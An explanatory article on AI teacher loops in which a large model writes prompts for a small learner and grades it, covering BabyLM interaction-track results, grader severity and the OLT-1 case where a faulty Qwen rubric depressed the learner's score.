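# AI teachers that write training conversations and grade the learner, and how a faulty scoring rubric misleads

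## What is an AI teacher loop, and what does its score measure?

An AI teacher loop is a way of training a model in which one AI system, the teacher, writes prompts or conversations for a second system, the learner. The learner replies, a grader judges the reply against written rules, and the training program uses that judgement to change the learner. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. The teacher is usually also the grader, though a separate model or a fixed program can grade instead. The teacher is typically a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the learner is a much smaller one.

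*Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) models its teacher loop on a caregiver and a child. The teacher passes on a limited amount of language, the learner trains on it, and the teacher receives a signal such as an exam score. Developers of such loops tend to treat the share of passing replies as a measure of what the learner can do. Whether that is justified depends on what else affects that share.

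### One round of the loop

In this invented example, a learner has met only everyday materials and simple comparisons. The teacher's instructions describe this level, and it writes, "Is a stone harder than bread?" The learner replies, "stone is hard". The grader receives the question, the reply and the rubric, which is the set of written rules for scoring. This rubric allows three verdicts: good, awkward and bad. The reply is true and on topic but leaves out the comparison, so the grader returns "awkward" and adds a better answer, "Yes, a stone is harder than bread."

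The training program can use this result as text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe such a loop in *BabyLM Turns 3*. They built it as a starting point for entrants to BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on at most 100 million words. The learner completes unfinished passages, and the teacher rewrites each completion for grammar, coherence and relevance. The learner then trains on the corrected passage, and afterwards on a comparison of the two versions. The loop has no separate verdict, so the teacher's version always counts as the winner, even when the learner's had little wrong with it.

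Other loops turn the judgement into a number, the reward, and adjust the learner so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the learner continues a fairy-tale opening and the teacher scores the story from 0 to 3 each for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combines the sum of these scores with a bonus for length. With the paper's weights, the teacher's scores can contribute about 71% of the highest possible reward and length the other 29%. These shares leave out a further term that holds the learner close to its starting point. So even a reward that works as its designers intended may include something besides quality.

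A fixed test set, by contrast, gives every version of the learner the same questions and uses the same answer key, so a rise in score between versions cannot come from easier questions. Mayer Martins and colleagues tested their storyteller separately on BabyLM's shared tests, several of which need no AI grader. In those, a program takes two nearly identical sentences, one less acceptable than the other, and checks which one the learner treats as more probable.

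In a teacher loop, the questions can change and become harder. The question-writing instructions in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) include how most students answered the last question and call for a new one that differs from it by one step of reasoning. Presumably the step makes the question harder after success and easier after failure. This is a sensible way to teach, but a learner can improve for weeks while its pass rate stays the same.

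### Why a developing model needs someone to write for it

Many of these projects belong to developmental AI, which covers systems that learn in stages, each building on the one before, or from roughly as much language as a child encounters. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 building a program like a child's mind and educating it, instead of imitating an adult's mind directly. Roboticists took up the suggestion around 2001, and *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes the process they aim for as open-ended and cumulative.

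The idea of stages comes from developmental psychology, especially the work of Jean Piaget. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) explains that in stage theories, complex abilities build on simpler ones. A child at one of Piaget's later stages, for example, begins to understand that rearranging things does not change how many there are. Ordering exercises from easy to hard is only part of teaching in stages. *Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots, adds that the learner's body, its reachable goals and its way of representing the world can all change as it develops. *Formal Raising* (2026) notes that in Turing's proposal, the teacher may not fully understand the machine's internal state. This matters for grading because such a teacher can judge the machine only by its replies.

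Suitable text for staged learning is hard to find. Mayer Martins and colleagues estimate that a child meets between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, while the largest models train on about 10 trillion. Developers of large models can collect more text when they want it, but a staged learner needs text that uses what it already knows and goes one step further, and nobody has published such text for each stage of a particular model. Josh T, discussing the staged model OLT-1 in *Origin Part 3*, remarks that the internet consists of writing for adults. Recordings of real children are expensive to make and transcribe.

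Researchers use large language models to write such conversations because the models produce them quickly and in any quantity, but the text may not suit the learner's stage. In *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) compared conversations that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for children of 2, 5, 10 and 15 with transcripts of real talk. The vocabulary matched fairly well, but sentences with at least two predicates made up 51 to 83% of the synthetic sets, against 9 to 27% of the natural ones. The paper presents work in progress, though a gap that large is hard to attribute to details of method. A label such as "for age 5" records only what someone asked the teacher to write, so the text's actual difficulty has to be measured.

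### Four things behind one number

Whether a reply passes depends on four things: difficulty, the learner's ability, the rubric, and the grader's severity, meaning how harshly it scores replies of the same quality compared with other graders.

A learner's score depends on the rubric as well as the answer. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of what each level of performance looks like. The earlier answer, "stone is hard", would earn two marks out of three under a rubric with separate criteria for truth, relevance and completeness. The same answer to the same question would earn nothing if the only criterion were "answers the question".

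Even with a sound rubric, the score can depend on which AI does the grading. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI graders apply the same 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports from three automated research systems. OpenAI's system met 62% of the criteria, weighted by importance, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 77% according to Gemini 3 Flash. However, both graders ranked the three systems in the same order.

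In the preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured severity on a larger scale, with hypotheses and analysis rules fixed in advance. Twelve AI graders scored the same 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient grader scored 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve tracked the human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation shows whether a grader puts better essays above worse ones, and it does not change if the grader takes 100 points off every essay. A developer who picks a grader by this correlation therefore learns nothing about its severity.

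Educational testing has a standard way of writing these influences down, the many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to AI graders. Their case is the rating of hate speech, but the model carries over to a learner's replies. For a plain pass or fail it reads:

log (chance of a pass ÷ chance of a fail) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the learner's ability, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the grader, and τ is the threshold between one verdict and the next, which the rubric largely sets in a teacher loop. If θ = 1 and the other terms are zero, the chance of a pass is 73%. Raising any one of δ, α or τ by two units lowers the chance to 27%, and so does giving the original question to a weaker learner with θ = −1.

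The score adds the effects of the four causes together, so nobody can tell from a low score alone how much each one contributed. Statisticians can separate the causes when several graders score the same replies or several learners answer the same questions. But an ordinary teacher loop has one learner, one grader and one rubric, and it may never ask the same question twice.

### The equation for the measured pass rate

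For a test with two outcomes there is a simpler account, which puts the grader's mistakes in plain view. A false fail is a correct or appropriate reply that the grader marks down. A false pass is a wrong or empty reply that it accepts. Let p be the true share of correct replies, s the chance that a correct reply passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. The pass rate that the loop reports, q, is then on average

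q = ps + (1 − p)f

The term ps is the share of replies that are correct and pass, and (1 − p)f is the share that are wrong but still pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation in different notation. Ability and difficulty affect p, while the rubric and the grader's severity mainly affect s and f.

If a learner answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a harsh grader that passes 40% of correct replies (s = 0.40) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05) will pass 24 correct replies and 2 wrong ones. The reported pass rate is therefore 26%. With a good grader (s = 0.95, f = 0.05), a learner that answered only about 23% of its questions correctly would get the same score.

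The harsh grader also makes the learner's progress look smaller than it is, as the table shows. The lenient grader's error rates come from an example in Lee and colleagues.

| True share correct (p) | Pass rate, harsh grader (s = 0.40, f = 0.05) | Pass rate, lenient grader (s = 0.90, f = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
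| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

With the harsh grader, a flawless learner scores 40%, and a real gain of 20 points shows up as 7. The lenient grader scores weak learners too high and strong ones slightly too low, and its false passes and false fails cancel at p = 0.75. Except where errors cancel this way, the raw pass rate equals the true one only if the grader is perfect, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also states. Developers who know s and f can solve the equation for p to correct the score, but they need human-checked replies to measure s and f.

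The equation simplifies by treating every reply as either correct or wrong, so anyone applying it to a loop with three verdicts must first decide whether "awkward" counts as a pass. It also uses the same s and f for every topic, although a grader may well judge greetings fairly but physics harshly.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Some grading error is random. The same grader gives the same reply a slightly higher mark on one occasion and a slightly lower one on the next, and over many rounds the differences cancel out. Pass-or-fail errors rarely cancel out exactly. A grader that gets one verdict in ten wrong, regardless of the reply, turns a true pass rate of 60% into 58%, which is still close enough for most purposes. The rate drops because more replies are correct than wrong, so the grader fails more correct replies than it passes wrong ones.

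Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. In the worked case, the grader fails 36 correct replies for every 2 wrong ones it passes, and that ratio stays the same in further rounds. With 100 independent replies, chance could easily move the measured 26% by 9 points in either direction. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to less than 1 point, but the score is still about 26% when the learner's true figure is 60%.

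Sunkavalli could compare the two kinds of error because each grader scored every essay at least three times. Differences between repeated scorings made up 7.8% of the variation in scores. Differences in graders' general severity made up 16.7%, and particular graders' disagreements about particular essays made up another 14.3%. Repeated scoring removes neither of these last two. Most graders gave an essay much the same score each time, but their scores could still be far from the human ones. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed with one of the harshest graders. Only 1% did the reverse, so that grader's pass rate was 55 percentage points below the human one. The human scores came from practice-essay websites and contain errors too, but those errors are unlikely to be that large.

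A systematic error can also change during a long run. When Sunkavalli moved from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next, the average score for the same essays dropped by 133 points out of 1,000. If a developer's grader changed version halfway through training, the learner's score could fall in the same way even if the learner had not become worse.

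## Who trains models this way, and what has it gained them?

Most published teacher loops come from university researchers, who use them to train small language models on roughly as much text as a child hears, and from companies, which use them in the later stages of training large ones. The gains for small models have been modest so far. They tend to improve at whatever the teacher rewards but barely improve on general tests of grammar or knowledge. Large models have gained more, possibly because they start with more ability for a reward to build on.

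### An early teacher that chose the lessons

In 2021, ter Hoeve and colleagues built a teacher that picked 10 sentences from a stock of 100 instead of writing its own. The learner trained on those sentences and then took an exam of 10 new ones. The exam measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The program used the result to adjust the teacher so that it would pick more useful sentences for the next learner.

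The languages were artificial. In one task, half the available training sentences used only the letters a to j and the other half only k to t, while the test used a to j. Random picking left the learner with an average perplexity of 161 even in its most favourable set of runs, compared with 15 when every sentence came from the a-to-j half. The teacher learned to pick from that half. In a harder task, where sentences differed in how their letters repeated, the teacher moved towards the best strategy but had not fully reached it when the runs ended.

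This loop needed no grader, because perplexity is calculated from the learner's own probabilities. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a reply answers a question or a story makes sense, and later projects used large language models to judge this.

### The BabyLM interaction track

BabyLM added an interaction track in 2025. The challenge attracts researchers partly because they can train a model from scratch on a small budget. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on an entry to the current round, also cites researchers' control over the models' input and course of learning as an advantage.

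Under the call for papers by Charpentier and colleagues, a learner could train on at most 100 million words of text, including anything the teacher wrote for it, and could write no more than 100 million words itself. It could go over its text several times, up to a total of 1 billion words, including repeats and its own writing. The teacher had to come from a fixed list, on which the most capable model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The teacher could give the learner text or scores, but not its internal states or the probabilities it assigned to words.

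The limits apply to what the learner reads and writes, but the teacher had already trained on far more text than any child hears. A learner that improves under such a teacher therefore benefits indirectly from much more than 100 million words.

The organisers announced two baselines (worked examples for entrants to beat), which use different training methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses a numerical reward to make high-scoring replies more likely, in small, limited steps. DPO (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the model as a reference. SimPO (simple preference optimization) uses the same kind of pairs but no frozen copy, and averages the probability over each reply's length so that long and short replies can be compared fairly.

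One baseline used PPO with a reward model, a small model that only predicts a score. The organisers trained the reward model on transcripts of children and caregivers to predict whether an utterance would draw a "communicative response" from the caregiver. In related work by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, this response was a request for clarification. An utterance likely to draw a communicative response earned 0, and any other earned 1. Utterances that were too short or ran on without ending earned −1.

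The other baseline was the correction loop described earlier, run for 20 rounds with Llama as the teacher. The learner was GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI design that the organisers trained from scratch. It was given the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each passage and wrote a continuation. In each round, it trained on the corrected passages seven times, and twice more with SimPO.

### What the 2025 entrants gained

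Four participants entered ten models. The storyteller by Mayer Martins and colleagues won with an average score of 37.6, against 37.3 for the correction baseline (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). In another track, the organisers tested the same GPT-2 design trained without any teacher, which is a more useful comparison.

| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
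|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no teacher | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, teacher corrections (SimPO) | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, teacher's story scores (PPO) | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, no teacher (best version) | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Both teacher loops beat plain GPT-2 by a little over one point on average. The whole gain comes from the human-likeness scores, which measure, for example, whether the model assigns low probability to words where human readers slow down. Both scored slightly below plain GPT-2 on the language tasks.

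The human-likeness score may also be unreliable. One part of it compares the order in which a model and children learn words. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* that this part rested on one to five words for their own models. GPT-BERT, which had no teacher and used a different design and training objective, finished about six points ahead of the winner. The organisers concluded that interaction does not yet work as well as training on natural text.

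Mayer Martins and colleagues also tested their learner immediately before and after the loop, in which it wrote 331,200 stories from the same opening line. Its accuracy at entity tracking (keeping track of what is where as a text goes on) rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. Its score on a set of tasks that require further training fell by 0.7 points, and most other results hardly changed. The gain in entity tracking makes sense, since writing a coherent story requires keeping track of its characters and objects.

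The paper claims that 1 million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of ordinary training. A learner trained on 90 million words and then through interaction scored higher than one trained on 500 million words without interaction. However, the scores came from the same Llama teacher that had supplied the rewards. The developers had adjusted its instructions to match their own judgement of the stories, which helps, but the comparison still can't show whether the stories were better or just suited this grader.

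Learners that had already trained on 90 or 200 million words gained the most. One that had trained on only 20 million learned to write longer stories, which the reward also encouraged, but the teacher scored those stories close to zero throughout.

### Showing the learner a better reply

Small models often write grammatical sentences that don't answer the question. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked their starting model what it liked to do in summer. It replied "What's the matter?" and went on to say how angry it was getting. They wanted to know whether a teacher's demonstrations could improve its answers. The "zone of proximal development" is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a learner can manage with help but not yet alone.

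Their learner had 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had trained on 100 million words. The researchers took short exchanges from transcripts of American telephone calls and had the learner write the next turn. Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to be brief and coherent and to avoid copying, then wrote a better one. The learner trained on these pairs in five rounds, each with new dialogues, using either CPO or ORPO, two training methods related to DPO. The researchers expected CPO to keep the learner closer to the teacher's wording and ORPO to give it more freedom.

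On BLiMP, the main sentence-pair test of grammar in BabyLM, the CPO version scored 75.7% and the ORPO version 75.0%, compared with 70.5% for the base model. On a supplement about dialogue and questions, the CPO version scored 67.7% and the base model 55.2%. World knowledge scores stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

It is hard to say how much of the gain over the base model the teacher caused. Learners that handled 4,096 tokens at a time instead of 1,024 went through the same teaching and reached only about 56% on BLiMP. The number of tokens, chosen before the teaching began, therefore changed the score by more than the gain over the base model.

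The researchers also judged ten conversations by hand. The two learners with the shorter span passed on grammar and cohesion, but all four learners failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. The teacher's turns failed on those four points too, so the standard may have been very strict, or talking with such a learner may have made the teacher's turns worse.

In a second experiment, the teacher adapted its language to a target proficiency level. It produced five candidate messages for each turn, and a program picked one by combining the teacher's ranking with the predicted difficulty. Difficulty rose over the five rounds from A2, an elementary level on the European scale for language learners, to C2, the highest, and a separate run reversed the order. The order made almost no difference to BLiMP accuracy, which was 75.2% after the final round with rising difficulty and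 75.3% with falling difficulty.

Salhan and colleagues suggest that demonstrations without continuing feedback could not improve the learner further. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the learner trained on better and worse replies in both experiments. A simpler possibility is that five candidates gave the program too little to choose from, whereas the earlier system they adapted used 20.

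### Which rewards helped on which tests

Padovani and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on one learner, so their study is more informative about rewards than any single entry. The learner had 135 million parameters and had trained only on about 10 million words of transcribed conversation between children and caregivers.

Two versions used DPO. In one, each pair contained a child's real reply to a caregiver and a random reply from elsewhere in the transcripts. In the other, a Llama model playing the child wrote the better reply. Four more versions used PPO, each with a different reward for the learner's answer to a caregiver:

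- Word overlap counted the words that the answer shared with the teacher's answer.
- Similarity of meaning compared the two answers with a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
- A language model's score came from a separate grader, OLMo 2 7B, which rated fluency and fit with the context from 0 to 5.
- Teacher confidence depended on how probable the teacher found the learner's answer.

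For the last of these, the teacher first wrote ten answers of its own. The program then counted how many of them the teacher found no more probable than the learner's answer. If k is that number, the reward is

r = 2(k ÷ 10) − 1

An answer that matches or beats eight of the ten earns 0.6, and one that beats none earns −1.

The table gives the results as percentages. In the dialogue test, the learner is correct when it assigns a higher probability to a child's real reply than to a random reply of the same length, so guessing scores 50%. Entity tracking offers five choices, so guessing scores 20%.

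| Version of the learner | Dialogue pairs | Entity tracking | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 64.3 | 30.7 | 56.1 |
| DPO, real replies | 68.4 | 32.7 | 55.6 |
| DPO, teacher-written replies | 64.9 | 31.3 | 55.5 |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
| PPO, similarity of meaning | 61.1 | 34.6 | 56.4 |
| PPO, language model's score | 60.6 | 36.0 | 55.3 |
| PPO, teacher confidence | 63.7 | 34.1 | 55.1 |

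Only DPO with real replies clearly helped on dialogue, and its training and test pairs were of the same kind. Replies written by the teacher added just 0.6 points. This fits the finding that conversations written by large models differ from real talk with children, and suggests that the difference matters for training.

All four PPO rewards made the learner worse at the dialogue test. Three of them improved entity tracking, and the language model's score improved it most. The word overlap reward pushed the learner below chance. Every version's BLiMP score changed by less than one point, and every version scored lower on a simpler grammar test limited to words in children's transcripts.

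The rewards were sometimes a poor guide to progress. With teacher confidence as the reward, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 while accuracy on the dialogue test slipped. The language model used as a grader almost never gave a 0 or a 5, and its rewards began to fall after about 3,000 training steps. It was also instructed to mark down short replies, an odd standard for a model of child speech. But Padovani and colleagues call the work a pilot study and did not search for the best training settings, so some of these rewards might do better with more careful tuning.

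A more recent study suggests that the type of test also matters. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained reward models on four kinds of caregiver feedback and applied them to small GPT-2-style learners. Gains were limited on sentence-pair tests but clearer in the learners' free writing. Structural alignment, which in dialogue research means echoing the other speaker's sentence structure, helped grammar most. Communicative feedback, the idea behind the PPO baseline, helped moderately. Rewards for staying on topic and for emotional tone did not improve grammar, although further analyses suggested they might support other parts of language learning.

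### The 2026 round

The interaction track lasted one year. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) folded it into the main text tracks because it had drawn too few entries and none had outperformed the models in the 100-million-word track. Whether the second reason holds depends on the measure. By average score, the interaction winner beat both prize-winners in the 100-million-word track (36.6 and 35.5) but trailed a model from a workshop paper (39.0). On language tasks alone, it scored 54.4, between the two prize-winners' 52.9 and 58.4.

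Entrants can still use a teacher, and the correction baseline remains. A new rule caps the number of rewards at 100 million, or 10 million in the smaller track. The organisers also cleaned the training text after work in the interaction track found that learners trained on it could produce hate speech. The hate speech made long conversations with a teacher hard to sustain. The organisers planned to hold the workshop in Budapest in late October 2026.

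### AI feedback in place of human labels

Developers of large models took up AI graders mainly to save human labour. To make a language model helpful and harmless, they had usually paid people to compare pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those choices and then applied PPO. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human comparisons about harm with a model's. The model first criticised and rewrote its own replies using a short list of principles the researchers had written, and trained on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of new replies and chose the better one according to a principle from the list. The researchers trained the reward model on those choices, but people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

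Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google measured the effect of replacing human feedback with AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human raters judged 88% of replies harmless after training with AI feedback, 76% after training with human feedback, and 64% before either. In summarising text, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well. Because people judged the replies, these gains, unlike the storytelling result, do not depend on the AI grader's own scores.

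### Rubric scores as rewards

A choice between two replies doesn't show what was wrong with the worse one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues gave each training question its own rubric. A strong language model wrote the criteria with the help of a reference answer, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a mistake to avoid. A grader then checked the learner's reply against them. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

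reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a medical question has three criteria: name the likely cause (weight 5), say when to see a doctor (3) and use plain language (1). A reply that names the cause in plain language but doesn't say when to see a doctor earns 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. A single pass-or-fail verdict would give it 1 or 0. Another version gives the grader the whole rubric and has it assign one overall score.

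The researchers compared this with a grader that gave an overall mark without a rubric for the question. The best rubric method improved results by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also uses an AI grader to score replies against rubrics, so it resembles the training much more closely than GPQA-Diamond, which has a fixed answer key. The 7% figure is therefore probably the better guide to how much the learner's general ability improved.

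### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation does away with the rubric altogether. The learner writes a reply, and the teacher works out how probable it would have found each token at that point in the text. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of a variant of the method, describes it as combining the detailed guidance of imitation with reinforcement learning's practice of training a model on its own output. In a common form, the score for one token is

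log (teacher's probability ÷ learner's probability)

If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it only 0.05, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the learner gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the score is about +1.1. A 200-token reply therefore gets 200 scores, whereas a verdict on the whole reply would provide only one. Padovani and colleagues' teacher-confidence reward uses the same kind of probability but gives the whole reply a single number.

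The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, directly compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. From the same starting point, the model scored 74.4% on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition after distillation and 67.6% after reinforcement learning. Distillation needed about a tenth of the computing time. The competition's answers are whole numbers, so a program can check them without an AI grader.

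Distillation treats likeness to the teacher as correctness. A short, childlike answer can be right and still contain words to which a large model would assign low probability, so distillation suits a learner that should end up resembling its teacher better than one that should pass through stages. BabyLM's rules exclude it because a learner trained on the teacher's probabilities must count the teacher's training text towards its own limit of 100 million words, and any large model's training text would exceed that.

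Developers without a larger model can use a copy of the learner as its teacher. The copy is given information the learner lacks, such as a worked solution, and uses it to score the learner's attempt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that early versions of this method reached about the same accuracy in mathematics as reinforcement learning while generating far less text, but that the models' solutions often become less varied as training continues.

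## What went wrong when an AI teacher graded OLT-1?

In April 2026, the developer of OLT-1, a very small model that learns in stages, reported that the model's AI teacher had been asking questions that were too hard and marking down acceptable replies. After he rewrote the teacher's instructions, the same model's score rose from 28% to 58%. His checks of the old questions and verdicts are good evidence that the old measurement was faulty. The evidence for the new score is much weaker, because he changed the questions and the marking rules together and collected only about 100 replies.

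### The learner and its teacher

Josh T reports in *Origin Part 1* that OLT-1 has 1.7 million parameters, about 75 times fewer than the version of GPT-2 he started from. The model works with 311 concepts and reads text letter by letter instead of in tokens. An encoder turns a sentence into 311 numbers that show how strongly it suggests each concept. Small circuits then process those numbers. For example, one compares things and another handles amounts. A decoder turns the result into a reply, one letter at a time.

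The developer adds abilities in stages. OLT-1 learned why things fall or float before it learned to hold a conversation, which included learning to say "I don't know." By April 2026 it had reached Stage 9, which covers counting and quantity. Its replies were typically under 15 words long. It passed 44 to 47% of the developer's own 79 tests and had not taken any standard language benchmarks.

The teacher was Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba. The developer ran it through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and doesn't say which size of the model he used. According to Josh T, Qwen wrote prompts in fifteen categories, such as greetings, physics, comparison and counting, and at three levels: simple, casual and hard. It graded OLT-1's replies good, awkward or bad, and rewrote the awkward and bad ones. These corrections went into a store of examples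 that OLT-1 draws on, and into its further training.

The main figure was an "understanding" score. The developer never defines it, but it appears to be the share of replies graded good or awkward. In his second test, the score doubled even though the share of replies graded good fell slightly. He attributed the rise to replies moving from bad to awkward, which would raise the score only if awkward replies counted towards it.

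### Where the account comes from

Almost everything known about OLT-1 comes from its developer, Josh T, who works under the name Fallen Angel Systems, a maker of AI security tools. He published the story in instalments on a website for programmers (Josh T, 2026), and the post about the faulty grader appeared on 17 April. *The Stove, the Sphinx, and the Dream State* describes the project as the work of one man with one $1,800 computer.

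The posts link to code for two of the company's security tools but not for OLT-1, and they quote only a handful of the model's conversations. Nobody outside the project appears to have tested the model or checked the figures. Josh T announced a provisional patent application for the training method in *Genesis*, but the filing is no evidence that the method works, because the US patent office doesn't examine provisional applications. Several posts refer to Josh in the third person, and one mentions bugs "that I would have missed" without him. This suggests that an AI assistant helped write them, which is another reason to treat the details with care.

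The developer reported his own mistake, which makes his account more credible. But correcting it also made his model look twice as good, so the report isn't entirely against his interest. An outsider can at best check whether his figures are consistent with each other and support his conclusions.

### A flat score over 2,455 rounds

The loop ran overnight for 2,455 rounds, in 25 batches. On average, OLT-1 scored 25% for understanding, and Qwen graded 10% of its replies as good. Understanding scores for the batches stayed between 20 and 30%, with no upward trend. At first, Josh T concluded that the model was stuck at its current stage.

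The 25% figure covers so many replies that chance accounts for less than 2 points either way, so another night of the same loop would probably have produced about the same score. A single batch of 98 replies can differ from the average by about 9 points through chance alone, so batches between 20 and 30% are to be expected even if neither the learner nor the grader changed.

Results for single categories varied much more. Classification (sorting things into kinds) scored 0% in one batch and 67% in another before falling back. But if the fifteen categories were equally common, each had only six or seven replies per batch. With six replies, a learner with a constant 25% chance of passing each one would by chance score 0% in about 18% of batches and at least 67% in about 4%.

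None of this suggested that the grader was at fault. After two days of debugging, the developer became suspicious because the numbers didn't look to him like those of a model that was learning. He then began to read the prompts.

### The prompts

The developer examined 211 prompts that Qwen had written at the "simple" level. They averaged 10.9 words, and 69% were compound, which he defines as containing conjunctions, embedded clauses or nested comparisons. Prompts at the casual and hard levels averaged 22 words, much longer than OLT-1's own replies, and 94% were compound.

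Josh T quotes four of the simple prompts. One joins the weights of a rock and a feather to the fear of being hit by the rock. Another states that ice is lighter than rock in water because of buoyancy, so it already contains the answer a learner might have been asked for. A third proposes building a boat to cheer someone up. The shortest reads, "You have five shiny metal coins in your pocket." The developer points out that this one isn't a question, and neither are the other three. A learner could respond to the coins in many sensible ways, and the prompt doesn't indicate which ones the grader will accept.

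The 69% figure is inexact because the developer doesn't explain how he identified compound prompts. A simple search for words such as "and" would also catch easy questions like "Are ice and snow cold?" He also doesn't compare OLT-1's results on compound prompts with its results on the other simple prompts, about 65 of the 211. A much higher pass rate on those would have been direct evidence that compound structure lowered its score. The audit shows that Qwen didn't write what the developer had in mind, but it doesn't show how many points OLT-1 lost as a result.

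### The verdicts

Under the rubric, "I don't know" counted as a good response if the topic was outside OLT-1's knowledge. The developer collected 216 replies of this kind, including variants such as "i haven't learned that yet". Qwen had graded 91% of them bad, 6% awkward and 3% good.

Some of those "bad" verdicts may have been correct. The rubric's clause covers only topics that OLT-1 hasn't learned, while the audit counts every "I don't know". If the model said it didn't know whether ice is cold, the clause would not apply. Josh T calls the replies honest, but we can't tell from the words alone whether the model had recognised a gap in its knowledge or was falling back on a habit. He had trained what seems to be an earlier, larger version of OLT-1 on data in which 40% of the replies were of this kind. *Origin Part 8* also reports that a later decoder answered "i don't know" whenever the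 question matched none of its stored phrases.

Still, it is unlikely that most of the 197 verdicts were justified. Many prompts joined several ideas, so OLT-1 must often have met something it had not learned, yet Qwen accepted the reply as good only six times. Finding the real number of errors would require sorting the 216 questions into familiar and unfamiliar topics, which the developer doesn't report doing.

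The developer also doesn't say how many rounds the audit covered, so it is unclear how far these verdicts lowered the score. If the 216 replies came from all 2,455 rounds, changing every bad verdict among them would have raised the score by 8 points, from 25% to 33%. But the audit of prompts found only 211 simple ones. If a third of all prompts were simple and both audits used the same rounds, the audits covered only about 630 rounds, and changing the verdicts would have added 31 points.

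Qwen also graded half-right replies harshly. It asked, "Why does ice float in water but metal sinks?" and OLT-1 replied, "Ice floats because it's less dense than water." Qwen graded this "bad" because the reply left out metal. The reply is true and answers half the question, so even a strict grader could have chosen "awkward" instead.

Josh T gives only this one example and doesn't count how often such verdicts occurred. In a post a week later, he mentioned that OLT-1's store of past replies already held almost exactly this sentence, so the model may have been repeating it. The reply may therefore show less knowledge of physics than it seems to, though the verdict was still unfair.

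### The re-test

The developer then froze OLT-1's weights (its parameters) so that the model could not improve during the test. Qwen still wrote the prompts and graded the replies, but with new instructions:

- Simple prompts had to contain one concept, no conjunctions and at most 10 words. The instructions listed good examples and banned compound prompts outright.
- Casual prompts could contain at most two closely linked concepts and no nested clauses.
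- The rubric gave credit for partial answers. A reply that correctly answered half of a compound question had to be graded at least awkward. An "I don't know" that stayed on topic was always good, while one that wandered off into something irrelevant was bad.

Josh T ran 100 rounds with this teacher and published the following comparison.

| Measure | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
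| Understanding score | 28% | 58% |
| Good verdicts | 14% | 12% |
| Comparison | 16% | 80% |
| Counting | 18% | 67% |
| Classification | 22% | 50% |
| Several concepts at once | 13% | 50% |
| Farewells | 100% | 100% |
| Simple prompts with compound structure | 69% | 0% |
| Average length of simple prompts | 10.9 words | 3.7 words |

He concluded that 58% was the model's real baseline and that the rubric had produced the lower figure.

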